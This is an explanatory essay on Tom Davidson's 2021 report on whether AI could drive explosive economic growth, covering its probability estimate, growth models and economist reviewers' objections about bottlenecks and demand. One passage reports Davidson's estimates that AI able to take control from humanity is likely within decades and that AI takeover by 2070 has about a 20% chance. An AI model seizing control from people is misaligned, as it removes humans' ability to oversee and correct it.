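# Tom Davidson's 2021 report on AI and explosive economic growth, and what its economist reviewers said

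## What did the report claim, and how did it reach its probability?

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. It has grown by about 3% a year since 1900. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), asked in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) whether this growth could become ten times faster before 2100. He concluded that it plausibly could if AI replaces human workers across most of the economy, but he thought a long slowdown was also plausible.

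Davidson defines explosive growth as gross world product (GWP) growing by more than 30% a year. An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, and one growing at 30% doubles in about 2.6. His plain-language companion post, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), illustrates the difference with familiar technologies. The first commercial mobile phone, in 1983, cost about $10,000 and took ten hours to charge for half an hour of talk. By 2021, around 3.5 billion people used smartphones. At ten times the pace, that change would have taken about four years, and the electrification of Britain and the United States, which ran from 1880 to 1950, would have taken seven.

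### The vocabulary of growth

Growth economists explain an economy's output in terms of labour, capital and total factor productivity. In a bakery, the bakers are labour and the ovens are capital. Total factor productivity, written as A, represents the level of technology, which is whatever lets the same bakers and ovens make more bread, such as a better recipe. An input is accumulable if its quantity rises when output rises. Capital is accumulable because the bakery's owner can spend the takings on more ovens. Labour no longer is, because since about 1880 people in the richer countries have had fewer children as they grew wealthier.

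Growth is exponential when its yearly percentage rate stays the same, as in a savings account that pays a fixed 3%. It is super-exponential when the rate itself keeps rising, as if the bank paid a higher interest rate as the balance grew. In a semi-endogenous growth model, research drives growth, but each further 1% improvement in technology takes more research than the last. A bottleneck is a slow task that everything else has to wait for, such as dough that needs two hours to rise no matter how many ovens are available.

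One more term matters for almost every dispute about the report. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input can stand in for another. Formally, it is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of ovens to bakers when the relative price of the two changes by 1%. A standard formula for output Y from capital K and labour L, giving the two equal weight, is

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

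With one unit each of ovens and bakers, multiplying the ovens by 100 raises output about thirtyfold if σ is 2. If σ is 0.5, output does not quite double, and adding more ovens could never take it past double because the shortage of bakers limits it. In many of the models that Davidson studied, explosive growth depends on whether AI pushes σ between capital and labour above 1. This condition is weaker than perfect substitution, since it requires only that some amount of capital, perhaps a very large one, can replace labour entirely.

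### Why Open Philanthropy asked

Davidson came to the subject from outside economics. He studied physics and philosophy at Oxford, taught science at a school in East London and worked as a data scientist before joining Open Philanthropy, according to *Tom Davidson on how quickly AI could transform the world*, a May 2023 podcast interview by 80,000 Hours. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, now lists him as a senior research fellow at Forethought, a research organisation, after a period at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

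Davidson's question came from a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, his colleague at Open Philanthropy. She had drafted a report on when "transformative AI" would arrive, which she defined as AI that makes gross world product grow by roughly 20–30% a year. She gave it about a 50% chance by 2050 and about 80% by 2100. An economist could object that growth forecasts already rule this out. If there were strong reasons to expect 3% growth until 2100, transformative AI in Cotra's sense could not arrive this century, whatever happened in computer science.

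Davidson set out to check whether economics gives good reason to dismiss the possibility of explosive growth, and concluded that it does not. This is easier to establish than the claim that explosive growth will happen, and people who cite the report can easily confuse the two.

Davidson made three arguments. First, models in which growth comes from new ideas can explain why growth sped up over ten thousand years. In these models, new ideas made it possible to feed more people, who then had more ideas, and AI workers could restart that loop. Second, standard models built to explain growth since 1900 typically also produce explosive growth if capital can replace labour. Third, even if one distrusts all these models, growth has risen greatly in the past, so 120 years of steady growth is not enough to rule out another rise.

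The historical argument and the one from standard models share part of their mathematics, as Davidson acknowledges in the companion post, so they should not count as fully independent evidence. Both also start from a demanding premise. As Davidson reads the models, AI would have to speed up automation across a very wide range of tasks in production, in research and in putting new technology to use. The argument from ignorance requires no premise about AI, but it supports an open mind more than it supports any particular probability.

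### From 45% to about 30%

The main text puts the probability of explosive growth this century at more than 10%, and Appendix G puts it at about 30%. Davidson was confident that the chance of sufficiently advanced AI arriving in time was above 30%, and that the chance of explosive growth then following was above one third. Multiplying these gives the main text's lower bound of 10%. The appendix gives his central estimates, which he offered as a pragmatic guide, not as watertight reasoning.

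Davidson first considered what level of AI he thought would be enough for explosive growth. His minimum was a "virtual worker", an AI system (or several working together) that can do any task a top-quality human could do remotely. He expected virtual workers to develop the necessary robotics quickly. Growth in his models can take a few decades to climb to 30%, so he set 2080 as the deadline for developing the virtual worker, though he suspected the climb would take years rather than decades.

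Davidson combined three sources to estimate that chance. Cotra's framework, which estimates when the computing power to train such a system will become affordable, had a best guess of about 70% by 2080 and a low estimate of about 40%. Davidson leaned towards the low end and used 50%, with a weight of 0.7. He took about 45% from a survey of AI researchers and about 15% from an earlier report of his own, and gave each a weight of 0.15. The weighted sum is 44%, which he rounded to 45%. With Cotra's best guess instead of his 50%, the result would be 58%. In a LessWrong forum post that reused the report's title, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, one reader was surprised to find Davidson more sceptical than most people at Open Philanthropy.

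Davidson then estimated the chance that such AI would tend to cause explosive growth if nothing unforeseen got in the way. He put about 80% of his confidence in theories that trace growth to ideas, which produce explosive growth for realistic parameter values. He raised the figure to 90% because several rival theories give the same result, then cut it back to 80% because all of the theories might fail in an economy where machines can replace people entirely. He also allowed a 25% chance that an unforeseen bottleneck would stop explosive growth, leaving a 75% chance that none would, though he admitted to having done "very little research" on this.

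Finally, he gave explosive growth a 2% chance even if no virtual worker arrives by 2080. The cause might be computer emulation of human brains, radical biotechnology or something nobody has thought of. Put together:

0.45 × 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.55 × 0.02 = 0.270 + 0.011 = 0.281

Davidson rounded this to about 30%, although the companion post gives his central estimate as around 25% and refers readers to the same appendix. He wrote that on a different day his answer might be as low as 15% or as high as 60%.

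A range this wide is to be expected when an estimate multiplies several judgement calls. If the chance of a virtual worker stays at 45% but everything after it is given the main text's minimum of one third, the result is about 16%. If the chance of a virtual worker is raised to near certainty, the result is about 60%. Davidson also noted that if he had judged the step from AI to explosive growth as a whole, he would have said about 75%, not the 60% that 0.80 × 0.75 gives. That change alone raises the total to about 35%. He did regard it as robust that explosive growth, steady growth and slowing growth each deserve a probability of more than 10%.

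Davidson rated a slowdown the most likely outcome. He gave about 40% to a century in which GWP per person grows by less than 1.5% a year on average and never speeds up much. Most of this comes from the branch without a virtual worker, where he put the chance of slowing growth at 65% (0.55 × 0.98 × 0.65 is about 0.35). Another 0.045 comes from cases where the AI arrives but doesn't tend to cause explosive growth, half of which he expected to slow down anyway. He reasoned from semi-endogenous growth theory that steady growth since 1900 has needed an exponentially rising number of researchers, which is hard to keep up as population growth slows. He gave about 25% to growth within its recent range and about 8% to a rise above 5% a year that stops short of 30%.

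The 30% is the probability that GWP per person will grow by more than 30% a year for more than ten years, starting before 2100. Ten years of growth at exactly 30% would make the average person almost 14 times richer. Davidson told a reader of the companion post in October 2021 that the appendix assumes civilisation does not collapse from any cause. He would count an upheaval caused by AI that unexpectedly prevented growth among the unforeseen bottlenecks. For anyone who puts the chance of collapse this century at 10%, the 28% estimate falls to about 25%.

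### Eight reviewers

Open Philanthropy published the reviews of everyone who gave permission, and Davidson lists eight names in Appendix H. Four reviewed the final version:

- Benjamin Jones, an economist who had written on AI and growth with Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones
- Dietrich Vollrath, a growth economist
- Paul Gaggl, an economist interested in whether innovation replaces workers or complements them
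- Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had written on economic growth and existential risk

The other four reviewed earlier drafts:

- Anton Korinek, an economist of AI
- Jakub Growiec, whose growth model replaces capital and labour with "hardware" and "software"
- Phillip Trammell, co-author with Korinek of a survey of the theory on AI and growth
- Ben Garfinkel, who had criticised some of the best-known arguments about AI risk

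Davidson changed the report significantly after some of the draft reviews, so a criticism in those reviews may concern a passage that no longer exists. At least one of the eight reviewers has kept working on the question. Trammell worked with Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) on *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey of economists and others.

In *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, Jones praised the report's balance and clarity but disagreed with its probability. He declined to give a number and wrote that 30% growth struck him as "very unlikely". He accepted that AI could in theory change the path of growth, either by automating everything in production or by greatly increasing the capacity to innovate, but he doubted that either would happen without some slow task holding back the rest.

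Gaggl was friendlier to the report. He spent about seven hours on the material and agreed in *Comments from reviewer* that there is a "positive probability" of explosive growth driven by AI, "at least for some time", but he found it more questionable how long such growth could last. He wrote "Who knows" about whether growth would pass 30%, and sided with those who plead ignorance.

Gaggl's and Jones's verdicts differ more in tone than in content. A 3% chance, for example, is both positive and very unlikely, so it would fit either verdict. Neither reviewer gave a figure to compare with Davidson's 28%. Gaggl did not endorse that number, and Jones did not rule out the outcome.

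### The first factor since 2021

The most outdated input to the calculation is the 45% probability of a virtual worker by 2080. Part of that estimate never took account of what AI could do. Davidson's earlier report, the source of the 15% estimate, used only how long people had been trying to build such AI, how much they had invested and their lack of success so far. Holden Karnofsky, who had prompted the work on explosive growth, gave the earlier report's central estimates in *Forecasting Transformative AI* as 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. This method is useful when there is little other evidence, but there is now a good deal more.

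Davidson's views had changed by 2023. He told 80,000 Hours that AI capable of taking control from humanity was "pretty likely" within 20 years, or by about 2043. In his main scenario, AI would make AI researchers perhaps five times as productive within 10 to 15 years, and do all of their computer-based work not long afterwards. Asked whether explosive growth was the default once AI could match people, he called it "a default" but gave no probability. In the same interview, he gave a probability of about 20% for a different event, AI taking over by 2070.

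In his review, Jones did not think that machine learning was "anywhere close to taking over general cognitive functions", and he expected that a different kind of AI would have to come first. That view was reasonable in 2021 but is out of date by late 2026. General-purpose models, which are still products of machine learning, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and have proved theorems that had been open for decades. They are not yet virtual workers, because Davidson's definition covers every task that a top employee could do remotely. The models still fall short of good human staff on long, loosely specified work, though the definition allows until 2080 to close that gap.

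If the chance of a virtual worker by 2080 is 90% and Davidson's other inputs are unchanged, the probability of explosive growth rises from 28% to about 54%, and that of a slowdown falls from 40% to about 15%. Even if the virtual worker were certain, the probability of explosive growth would be only 60%, because the 80% and the 75% still apply. Jones's objections are about those two inputs, which matter more as the virtual worker becomes more likely. Doubling the chance of an unforeseen bottleneck, from 25% to 50%, would have lowered Davidson's 2021 probability by nine percentage points, but it would lower the probability by twenty points if the virtual worker were certain.

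## Why would AI workers speed up growth if ideas are getting harder to find?

Output per person in the United States has grown steadily since 1870, at about 2% a year. Over the past ten thousand years, however, GWP growth has sped up. In the estimates Davidson used, it first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Extending the American trend to 2100 gives continued growth of about 2% a year, while extending the long-run GWP trend gives explosive growth within a few decades. Choosing between these forecasts requires knowing why growth rose for so long and why it then stopped rising.

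### The loop between people and ideas

A town can double its bread production by opening a second bakery with its own ovens and bakers. It doesn't need a new recipe, because any number of bakeries can use the same one. Doubling labour and capital therefore doubles output, and doubling technology as well more than doubles output.

For most of history all three inputs were accumulable. Better techniques produced more food, more food supported more people, and more people had more ideas. Each turn of this loop made the next one faster, so growth was super-exponential. Davidson cites a test by the economist Michael Kremer, who compared five regions cut off from one another since about 10,000 BCE: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. Their order by technology in 1500 matched their order by initial population. The chance of such a match by luck is 1 in 120, but something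 other than population could explain it. Eurasia, for example, seems to have had better plants and animals to domesticate.

The loop ended around 1880 with the demographic transition, the shift to smaller families in the richer countries. New ideas still raised output, but the extra output made people richer and better educated instead of more numerous. Capital and technology could still accumulate, but without labour accumulating too, they were not enough to keep growth accelerating.

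If AI could do any human job, a company could spend its revenue on more AI workers, as it does now on equipment, and some of those workers would do research. Davidson argues that more output would then lead to more labour, as it did before 1880, but through investment instead of births.

### What the long record predicts

David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's at Open Philanthropy, fitted a model to GWP since 10,000 BCE. Leaving out its random element and a very small correction, the model is

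growth rate of Y = s·Y^B

where Y is GWP and s is a constant. If B is above zero, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. Roodman's estimate of B was about 0.55, so each doubling of GWP multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. His median date for the first year of explosive growth was 2043, with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065.

The fitted curve puts growth in 2020 at about 7%, roughly twice the real figure. Roodman's model treats the random shocks to growth in each period as independent of the last, so half a century of growth below its predictions does little to lower the forecast for the next decade. Davidson built a cruder model that starts from actual recent growth. He divided history into periods in which GWP rose by a factor of 1.6, recorded how much the growth rate changed from each period to the next, and projected forward by drawing from those changes at random. This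 moved the median date for explosive growth to 2084, and giving less weight to older periods moved it to 2093. The new model also gave a 10% chance of explosive growth by 2036 and about a 15% chance that it would never come.

Both medians depend on how much of the past goes into the data. They move as follows when the earliest observations are dropped:

| Data begin in | Median year, Roodman's model | Median year, Davidson's model |
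|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 2043 | 2093 |
| 1 CE | 2051 | 2092 |
| 1000 | 2091 | 2082 |
| 1300 | 2098 | 2089 |
| 1600 | 2171 | 2117 |
| 1800 | 2213 | 2302 |

Roodman's model fits the three shortest series badly, so its last three dates are especially shaky.

Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed the draft, found very little sign of smooth acceleration in the pre-industrial data, which he considered highly unreliable. According to Davidson, Garfinkel thinks that growth may instead have risen in one slow step between about 1500 and 1900, and that new ideas were not the main source of growth before the industrial revolution.

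Davidson found only weak acceleration in the data before 1600. When Roodman's model is fitted to those years alone, B is only 0.18 and the median date is 2951. Davidson accepts that the true growth rate may have been roughly flat from 5000 BCE to 1600. If it was, the historical argument loses most of its evidence, although a single past step up in growth would not rule out another.

Neither set of dates accounts for the demographic transition or includes a forecast of AI. Davidson trusts such models only if something once again makes the supply of labour grow as output grows. The case for explosive growth therefore depends more on models of the modern economy, which have to account for the diminishing returns to research.

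### How much harder ideas are to find

Growth economists often describe research with the equation

dA/dt = A^φ·X

where A is technology, X is research effort and dA/dt is how fast technology improves. The parameter φ (phi) measures how existing technology affects new research. Better tools push it up, and the using-up of easy discoveries pushes it down. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology as X/A^(1−φ). For that rate to stay constant, X has to grow as fast as A^(1−φ), so

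growth of technology = growth of research effort ÷ (1 − φ).

Davidson's most pessimistic value for φ, −2.1, comes from Nicholas Bloom and co-authors, who estimated it from about 80 years of American data. At that value, research effort must grow by 3.1% for every 1% of growth in technology to keep technology growing at a steady rate. Once technology has doubled, keeping the same pace takes about 8.6 times as many researchers. If technology is growing at 1% a year and the number of researchers stops rising, the next doubling takes about 244 years, instead of the 70 it would take at a steady 1%.

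Davidson expects growth to slow because the share of people working in research can't keep rising forever. He cites an estimate by John Fernald and Charles Jones that the rise in this share accounts for 58% of growth since 1950.

Davidson thought it about 75% likely that growth in the population, and so in the number of researchers, explains the steady economic growth since 1900. Many rival models produce steady growth only if φ, or a similar parameter, equals exactly 1. At 0.9 growth would fade away, and at 1.1 it would explode. The economist Robert Solow, discussing one of these models, compared counting on such a coincidence to believing in the tooth fairy.

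Jakub Growiec, another reviewer of the draft, proved in 2007 that a wide class of models can't produce steady growth without an exact condition of this kind. He also helped Davidson see that such a condition is not always a flaw. Semi-endogenous models, for instance, need the population to grow exponentially, which it roughly did in the twentieth century.

Another possible explanation for the end of acceleration is that ideas became much harder to find after 1900, and the demographic transition mattered little. Estimates of φ do differ between periods. Charles Jones chose 0.5 to fit the past 10,000 years, far above Bloom's −2.1 for the twentieth century.

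Davidson tested this explanation with models in which population rises with output and land is fixed. In Kremer's version, growth accelerates if land's share of income is below 1/(1−φ). That limit is 2 when φ is 0.5, so growth accelerates whatever land's share is, but it falls to about 0.32 with Bloom's φ of −2.1. If population growth doesn't depend on output, economic growth is steady for any φ below 1. Davidson concluded that the demographic transition was the decisive change. But Kremer's high estimate of land's share was one third, just over the 0.32 limit. With that share and Bloom's φ, ideas getting harder to find would have ended the acceleration even if population had kept rising with output.

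### When machines do all the work

Suppose that machines can replace people in every job, including research. Capital K then takes the place of labour in both production and research:

Y = A·K
dA/dt = A^φ·K

If society invests a fraction s of its output and a fraction δ of its capital wears out each year, capital grows at the rate sA − δ. A rises more slowly as ideas get harder to find, but it keeps rising, so the growth rate of capital does too, whatever the value of φ.

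Full automation would not bring 30% growth at once, though. If s is 0.25, δ is 0.05 and A is 1/3, so that capital is worth three years of output, capital grows by 3.3% a year. For capital to grow by 30% a year, A has to reach 1.4, a little over four times as high.

How long that takes depends on φ. If technology is growing by 1% a year when automation is complete and φ is −2.1, capital growth in these equations passes 10% after about 44 years and reaches 30% after about 66. If φ is zero, it reaches 30% after about 46 years. In either case, AI workers who arrived in 2080, the deadline in Davidson's probability estimate, would come too late for explosive growth by 2100.

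For the climb to take years instead of decades, as he believes it would, the starting point must be better than this. If AI workers were cheap enough to build that A began at 1, capital would grow by 20% in the first year. The speed of the change therefore depends heavily on how much an AI worker produces relative to its cost, which φ doesn't measure.

Land and other fixed resources also weaken the result. Davidson added them to a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which production and research both use capital. In a simplified case, with capital receiving the same share α of income in both, growth accelerates without limit if

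α/(1 − α) > 1 − φ.

With φ rounded to −2, the right-hand side is 3. Capital's share of income, α, is about 0.4 today, so the left-hand side is only 0.67. If machines did all the work and fixed resources took 10% of income, α would be 0.9 and the left-hand side would be 9. The two sides are equal when α is 0.75, so explosive growth could still happen even with Bloom's steep decline in research yields, unless fixed resources took about a quarter of income or more.

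Philip Trammell, who also reviewed the draft, found an error in the proof of this condition and supplied a corrected one. Davidson thought the share might pass 0.75 by 2100. But it had risen by only 5% in the previous 20 years, and at that pace reaching 0.75 would take well over a century, so AI would have to make the share rise faster.

A similar conclusion holds in some models even without any automation of research. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, call it a robust result that automating all production, so that machines can copy themselves, would have a dramatic effect. In some models growth rises without limit, but in Growiec's hardware-and-software model it increases substantially and stays finite.

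### When only research is automated

Aghion and the two Joneses also described a case in which AI does all the research and growth still slows. They called the problem "search limits". In their model, machines produce ideas but people still produce goods:

Y = A·L
dA/dt = A^φ·K

With a fixed number of workers L, output can grow only as fast as technology. Over the long run, capital can grow only as fast as output, because people build machines out of what the economy produces. If φ is −2.1, a 1% rise in the number of research machines supports only about a 0.3% rise in technology. That adds about 0.3% to output, which supports a smaller increase in machines than the first, and the effect shrinks with each round. If φ is 0.5, the same 1% supports a 2% rise in technology, and the effect grows with each round. The effect grows only if φ is above zero, and Bloom's estimate is well below that.

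Davidson replied that growth would still jump for a time as AI greatly increased research effort. That is likely, but it could happen only once. His main reply was that automating a job is itself a research problem, so a vast AI research force would also find ways to automate the production of goods. The economy would then return to Y = A·K, where φ can't stop growth from rising. This answers the search-limits case if the remaining jobs can be automated. If people have to keep doing even one essential task, the disagreement is about whether that task would hold back growth.

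His third reply was that φ may be much higher in the technologies used to build AI. He cited an estimate of 0.8 for computer hardware from Bloom and co-authors themselves, and an estimate of 0.85 for machine-learning software based on data collected by Tamay Besiroglu. At 0.8, a 1% rise in research effort supports a 5% rise in performance. In a small model, Davidson separated the technology for making AI systems from technology in general. If φ is above zero for the AI technology, the number of AI systems grows super-exponentially, and these systems then drive progress everywhere else, even where φ is negative.

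In the wider economy, where φ is −2.1, research effort would still have to grow by a factor of 1.3^3.1, or about 2.3, every year for technology to improve by 30% a year. The figures of 0.8 and 0.85 also measure the performance of chips and programs, and a chip that runs twice as fast may not be worth twice as much to the economy. Davidson claimed only that a negative φ for the economy as a whole doesn't rule out explosive growth from automated research. His numbers support that claim, but they don't show that the software and hardware loop would be strong enough to cause explosive growth in the rest of the economy.

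### Research sectors that help one another

Davidson returned to this question with three economists, including Anton Korinek, who had reviewed the 2021 draft. Their paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), replaces the single research sector with a network of research fields. Progress in one field can make research in another more productive, as better software might help engineers design chips. Higher output can also pay for more research in every field. They call these effects the technological and economic feedback loops, and show that growth becomes explosive if the two together are strong enough to overcome the diminishing returns to ideas.

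This is a more general answer to the problem of ideas getting harder to find than the small 2021 model gives. A field where ideas are running out need not hold back the whole network if it receives enough help from other fields. Automation matters because it strengthens both loops. Progress in one field can supply research labour to another, and money can buy more researchers without the delay of people being born and trained.

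In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues automated all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors. The simulation reached a singularity, the point at which modeled growth becomes infinite, within six years. The example above took 66 years, even with every job automated, because it applies one pessimistic φ to the entire economy and starts with technology growing by 1% a year. The simulation gives software its own feedback loop and starts from the much faster pace of AI progress.

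Researchers already use AI to speed up AI research. According to *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, some observers see this as the early stages of a self-improvement loop, while others see more ordinary tools in work that people still direct. The important distinction for the simulation is between AI helping with software research and AI doing all of it. As long as people have to do part of the work, the number of people available can limit the loop. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result, provided that task automation advances fast enough.

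## Can a few slow sectors hold back the whole economy?

Benjamin Jones based his doubts about explosive growth mainly on the Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol. When a sector becomes very productive, its products become cheap and people spend a smaller share of their income on them. Slowly improving sectors then make up more of the economy and come to determine its growth rate.

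Jones gave the example of a farmer in Illinois who set a record in 2018 by harvesting 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one combine harvester. Such machines have made corn far cheaper but have added little to gross domestic product (GDP). Agriculture once made up about half of GDP and now makes up about 2%, so even doubling its productivity again would raise GDP by less than 2%.

Computers have far more uses than harvesters, but they haven't sped up growth either. Under Moore's Law, the number of calculations a dollar buys has grown by more than 30% a year, yet Jones noted that American productivity growth has, if anything, slowed over the same period. Charles Jones, his co-author on AI and growth, makes a similar comparison in an essay discussed in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million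 times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. Spending follows the pattern Baumol described. The share of American business income going to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3%, according to Charles Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026).

Harvesters and computers took over some jobs and left others to people, so we can't infer from them what would happen if machines did everything. Benjamin Jones addressed that case with another example, the self-driving car. It replaces the driver, but the passenger arrives no sooner, and putting more cars on the road could slow the journey. To travel faster, people would have to invent a faster kind of vehicle. Automating every task would therefore not be enough for explosive growth, because adding machines would also have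 to produce more of what people want from each task.

### Vollrath's two products

Dietrich Vollrath, another of the reviewers, made the argument from the side of demand. Suppose that people buy two products, and that productivity grows by 50% a year in product A and by 10% in product B. If people spend equally on both, overall productivity grows by the average, 30%. But people want some of each, as they do with shoes and concerts, so when A becomes cheap they spend less of their money on it. Once A takes only a tenth of spending, overall growth is

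0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 10% = 14%

and it keeps falling towards 10%. If productivity doubles every year in A and never improves in B, growth falls towards zero. The faster A improves, the sooner this happens.

By the same arithmetic, slow sectors would not prevent fast growth if even the slowest product improved by 20% a year, because the economy's growth rate would settle at 20%. Vollrath doubted that AI could improve a massage or an exercise class that quickly, and he didn't want dinner out with his wife to become more efficient. He guessed that people would turn to handmade goods and traditional services, whose inefficiency sellers would advertise.

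Vollrath's other main objection was that productivity can grow quickly without output growing at all. If productivity grew by 30% a year and a third of that reached wages, pay would double about every seven years. Someone who started work at 21 could retire by 35, or work 15 hours a week. But to cancel out 30% productivity growth, the labour and capital in use would have to shrink by about 23% every year, leaving about a quarter of them after five years. Davidson replied that if AI also produced the goods, people could stop working without reducing output. Vollrath agreed that this would probably be true eventually, but not within 50 to 100 years. Even then, he thought, people might choose to stop adding machines, since a family can use only so many robot servants.

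Vollrath put the chance of explosive growth in gross world product at about zero, even if AI could replace people in every task. He put the chance of explosive productivity growth at about 20%, mainly because AI could speed up research. If the stock of AI researchers grew by 20% a year, compared with the 2% possible for human researchers, productivity might grow about ten times faster.

He also thought that the report should start from modern growth of about 2% a year, not from the long historical acceleration. He illustrated the risk of extrapolating with his daughter, who tripled her weight in her first year and would have weighed 2.7 billion pounds at 18 if she had kept growing at that rate. Biology explains why she didn't, and he considered growth theory a better guide than a trend line, even though the theory relies on awkwardly exact conditions. Unlike Davidson, he did not see the exponential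 population growth in semi-endogenous models as a troubling condition of this kind.

Vollrath's near-zero probability is hard to reconcile with what he later conceded by email. Davidson pointed out that average world income is about a sixth of the American level, so catching up would multiply output by six before demand became a limit. Vollrath accepted this. He found comparisons with the very rich less convincing, because Jeff Bezos doesn't own 60,000 times as many refrigerators as he does, and the luxuries Bezos buys probably take a lot of labour by design. But he agreed that countries might keep spending on weapons as they became cheaper, and that people may always want more health. He was sure that productivity would reach a ceiling, possibly at 100 or 1,000 times its present level. Growth would slow before reaching such a ceiling, but a hundredfold rise is about 18 years of growth at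 30%, so there would be room for an explosive period first.

### Production as a set of tasks

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Aghion, Jones and Jones put the bottleneck argument into a formal model. Output comes from a large number of tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people. Here σ measures how easily one *task* can stand in for another, and it is below 1, so every task is essential. Davidson illustrates this with a cheese sandwich. If machines bake the bread and make the cheese but a person still puts the sandwich together, that person's speed limits how many sandwiches get made.

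The elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is easy to confuse with the elasticity between capital and labour. A machine may perfectly replace a worker in baking bread, even though more bread can't make up for missing cheese. By taking over more tasks, AI can make capital a better substitute for labour even if σ between tasks stays the same.

In the model, automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth only for a time. Automating the same fraction of the remaining tasks every year can keep growth steady, which would explain why a century of automation hasn't sped it up. For growth to accelerate, that fraction has to rise. If machines take over half of the remaining tasks in the first year, two thirds in the second and three quarters in the third, the automated share goes from 50% to 83% to 96%. Davidson points out that growth could keep accelerating this way even if automation is never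 complete, as long as the machines also keep improving.

### Fifty percent or fourfold?

In their exchange after the review, Jones told Davidson that even if AI did half of all tasks with infinite productivity, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson calculated that output would quadruple, using a σ of 2/3, which he understood to be standard. Jones said only that he had used "the usual bottleneck parameter".

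If all tasks count equally and the output of the other tasks stays fixed, output is multiplied by

(1 / share not automated)^(σ/(1−σ)).

For half of all tasks, this formula gives 4 when σ is 2/3, 2 when σ is 1/2, and Jones's figure of 1.5 only when σ is about 0.37.

Benjamin Jones's later work suggests a more likely source for his figure. In the usual example from his 2025 paper, *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, machines do half of the tasks but account for only a third of the spending, and σ is 1/2. When tasks differ in cost, the formula has to use the share of spending instead of the share of tasks. Two thirds of spending is not automated in this example, and 1 ÷ (2/3) is exactly 1.5. Jones and Tonetti derive this version of the formula and also get 1.5 for a third of GDP. Benjamin Jones didn't show his working in 2021, so this is an inference, but it fits his number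 without an unusual value of σ.

The two men were therefore probably answering different questions as well as using different values of σ. Davidson's AI transforms half of the economy, while Jones's improves machines that receive a third of the spending. The following table gives the increase in output for different assumptions, with the number of years of 30% growth it represents in brackets:

| Share of spending on tasks where productivity becomes infinite | σ = 0.3 | σ = 1/2 | σ = 2/3 |
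|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.2 times (0.7) | 1.5 times (1.5) | 2.25 times (3.1) |
| Half | 1.3 times (1.1) | 2 times (2.6) | 4 times (5.3) |
| 90% | 2.7 times (3.8) | 10 times (8.8) | 100 times (17.6) |

Even Davidson's fourfold gain is well short of the nearly fourteenfold rise that ten years of explosive growth would bring. Under this formula, AI would have to transform 73% of the economy to produce that rise if σ is 2/3, 93% if σ is 1/2 and 99.8% if σ is 0.3.

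These figures leave out what happens to the workers whose tasks AI takes over. Suppose that people at first do all the tasks, with the same number of workers on each, and AI then takes over half the tasks. The remaining tasks can then have twice as many workers. If that doubles their output, the total gain rises from 4-fold to 8-fold when σ is 2/3, and from 2-fold to 4-fold when σ is 1/2. The share that AI must transform for ten years of explosive growth falls to 58%, 73% and 84% for the three values of σ. This is a best case, since it assumes that workers can switch to any job at once and do it well, such as a translator becoming an electrician. The calculation that Jones probably had in mind has no such gain, because the improving machines already do their tasks without people.

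The formula also leaves out new investment and any progress in the remaining tasks, which would both raise output. Productivity cannot be infinite, but finite gains can produce most of the same increase in output. If σ is 1/2, making half of the tasks ten times as productive multiplies output by 1.8, compared with a maximum of 2.

### Ways around a bottleneck

Davidson accepted that bottlenecks would slow growth eventually, but he saw several ways around them. One was that if AI automated every task, no slow human tasks would remain. Jones largely accepts this. In Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*, he said that robots matching people physically and mentally could produce "really rapid growth and higher standards of living". His example of the self-driving car is still a problem for the simplest models of full automation, in which more machines always mean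 more output. To speed up travel, Davidson has to rely on AI inventing something faster than a car.

People may also want a human carer, priest or athlete however good the machines are. Davidson replied that a single group without this preference could grow explosively and eventually dominate gross world product (GWP). He also thought that machines could provide military technology and control of resources, and that it was unlikely everyone would let spending on these shrink to almost nothing. Both replies make explosive growth in GWP more plausible, but in either case much of the extra output might be things that most people don't consume.

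Another way around a slow task is to reorganise the work so that nobody needs to do it. History gives this some support. Davidson notes that the economy contains a huge number of essential tasks, and none has yet permanently stopped productivity growth. But growth was about 2% a year as the economy got around past bottlenecks, and explosive growth would require it to get around them much faster.

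Davidson also expected a temporary surge. Expert thinking is scarce, so plentiful AI doctors, lawyers and teachers might raise output a great deal before the Baumol effect slowed growth. Jones saw no reason for a delay, because prices fall as soon as quantities rise. Suppose that AI doubles productivity every year in half of all tasks, productivity in the rest stays constant, and σ is 1/2. Output grows by 33% in the first year, 20% in the second, 11% in the third and 6% in the fourth. There is a surge, as Davidson expected, but growth starts slowing immediately, as Jones argued, and passes 30% for only one year. Faster progress would raise peak growth, but output could still no more than double. A longer surge requires AI to keep moving into new tasks.

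Davidson lastly suggested that AI could provide new things that people value. It might invent treatments that let people live for more than 1,000 years, or control robots that do construction work. If a new product took half of all spending and its productivity grew by 60% a year, total growth would be 30% even if nothing else improved. People would have to want so much of it that its share of spending didn't fall as it became cheaper, and health is the most promising candidate. Vollrath also thought new products could stop slow sectors from holding back growth, at least for a while.

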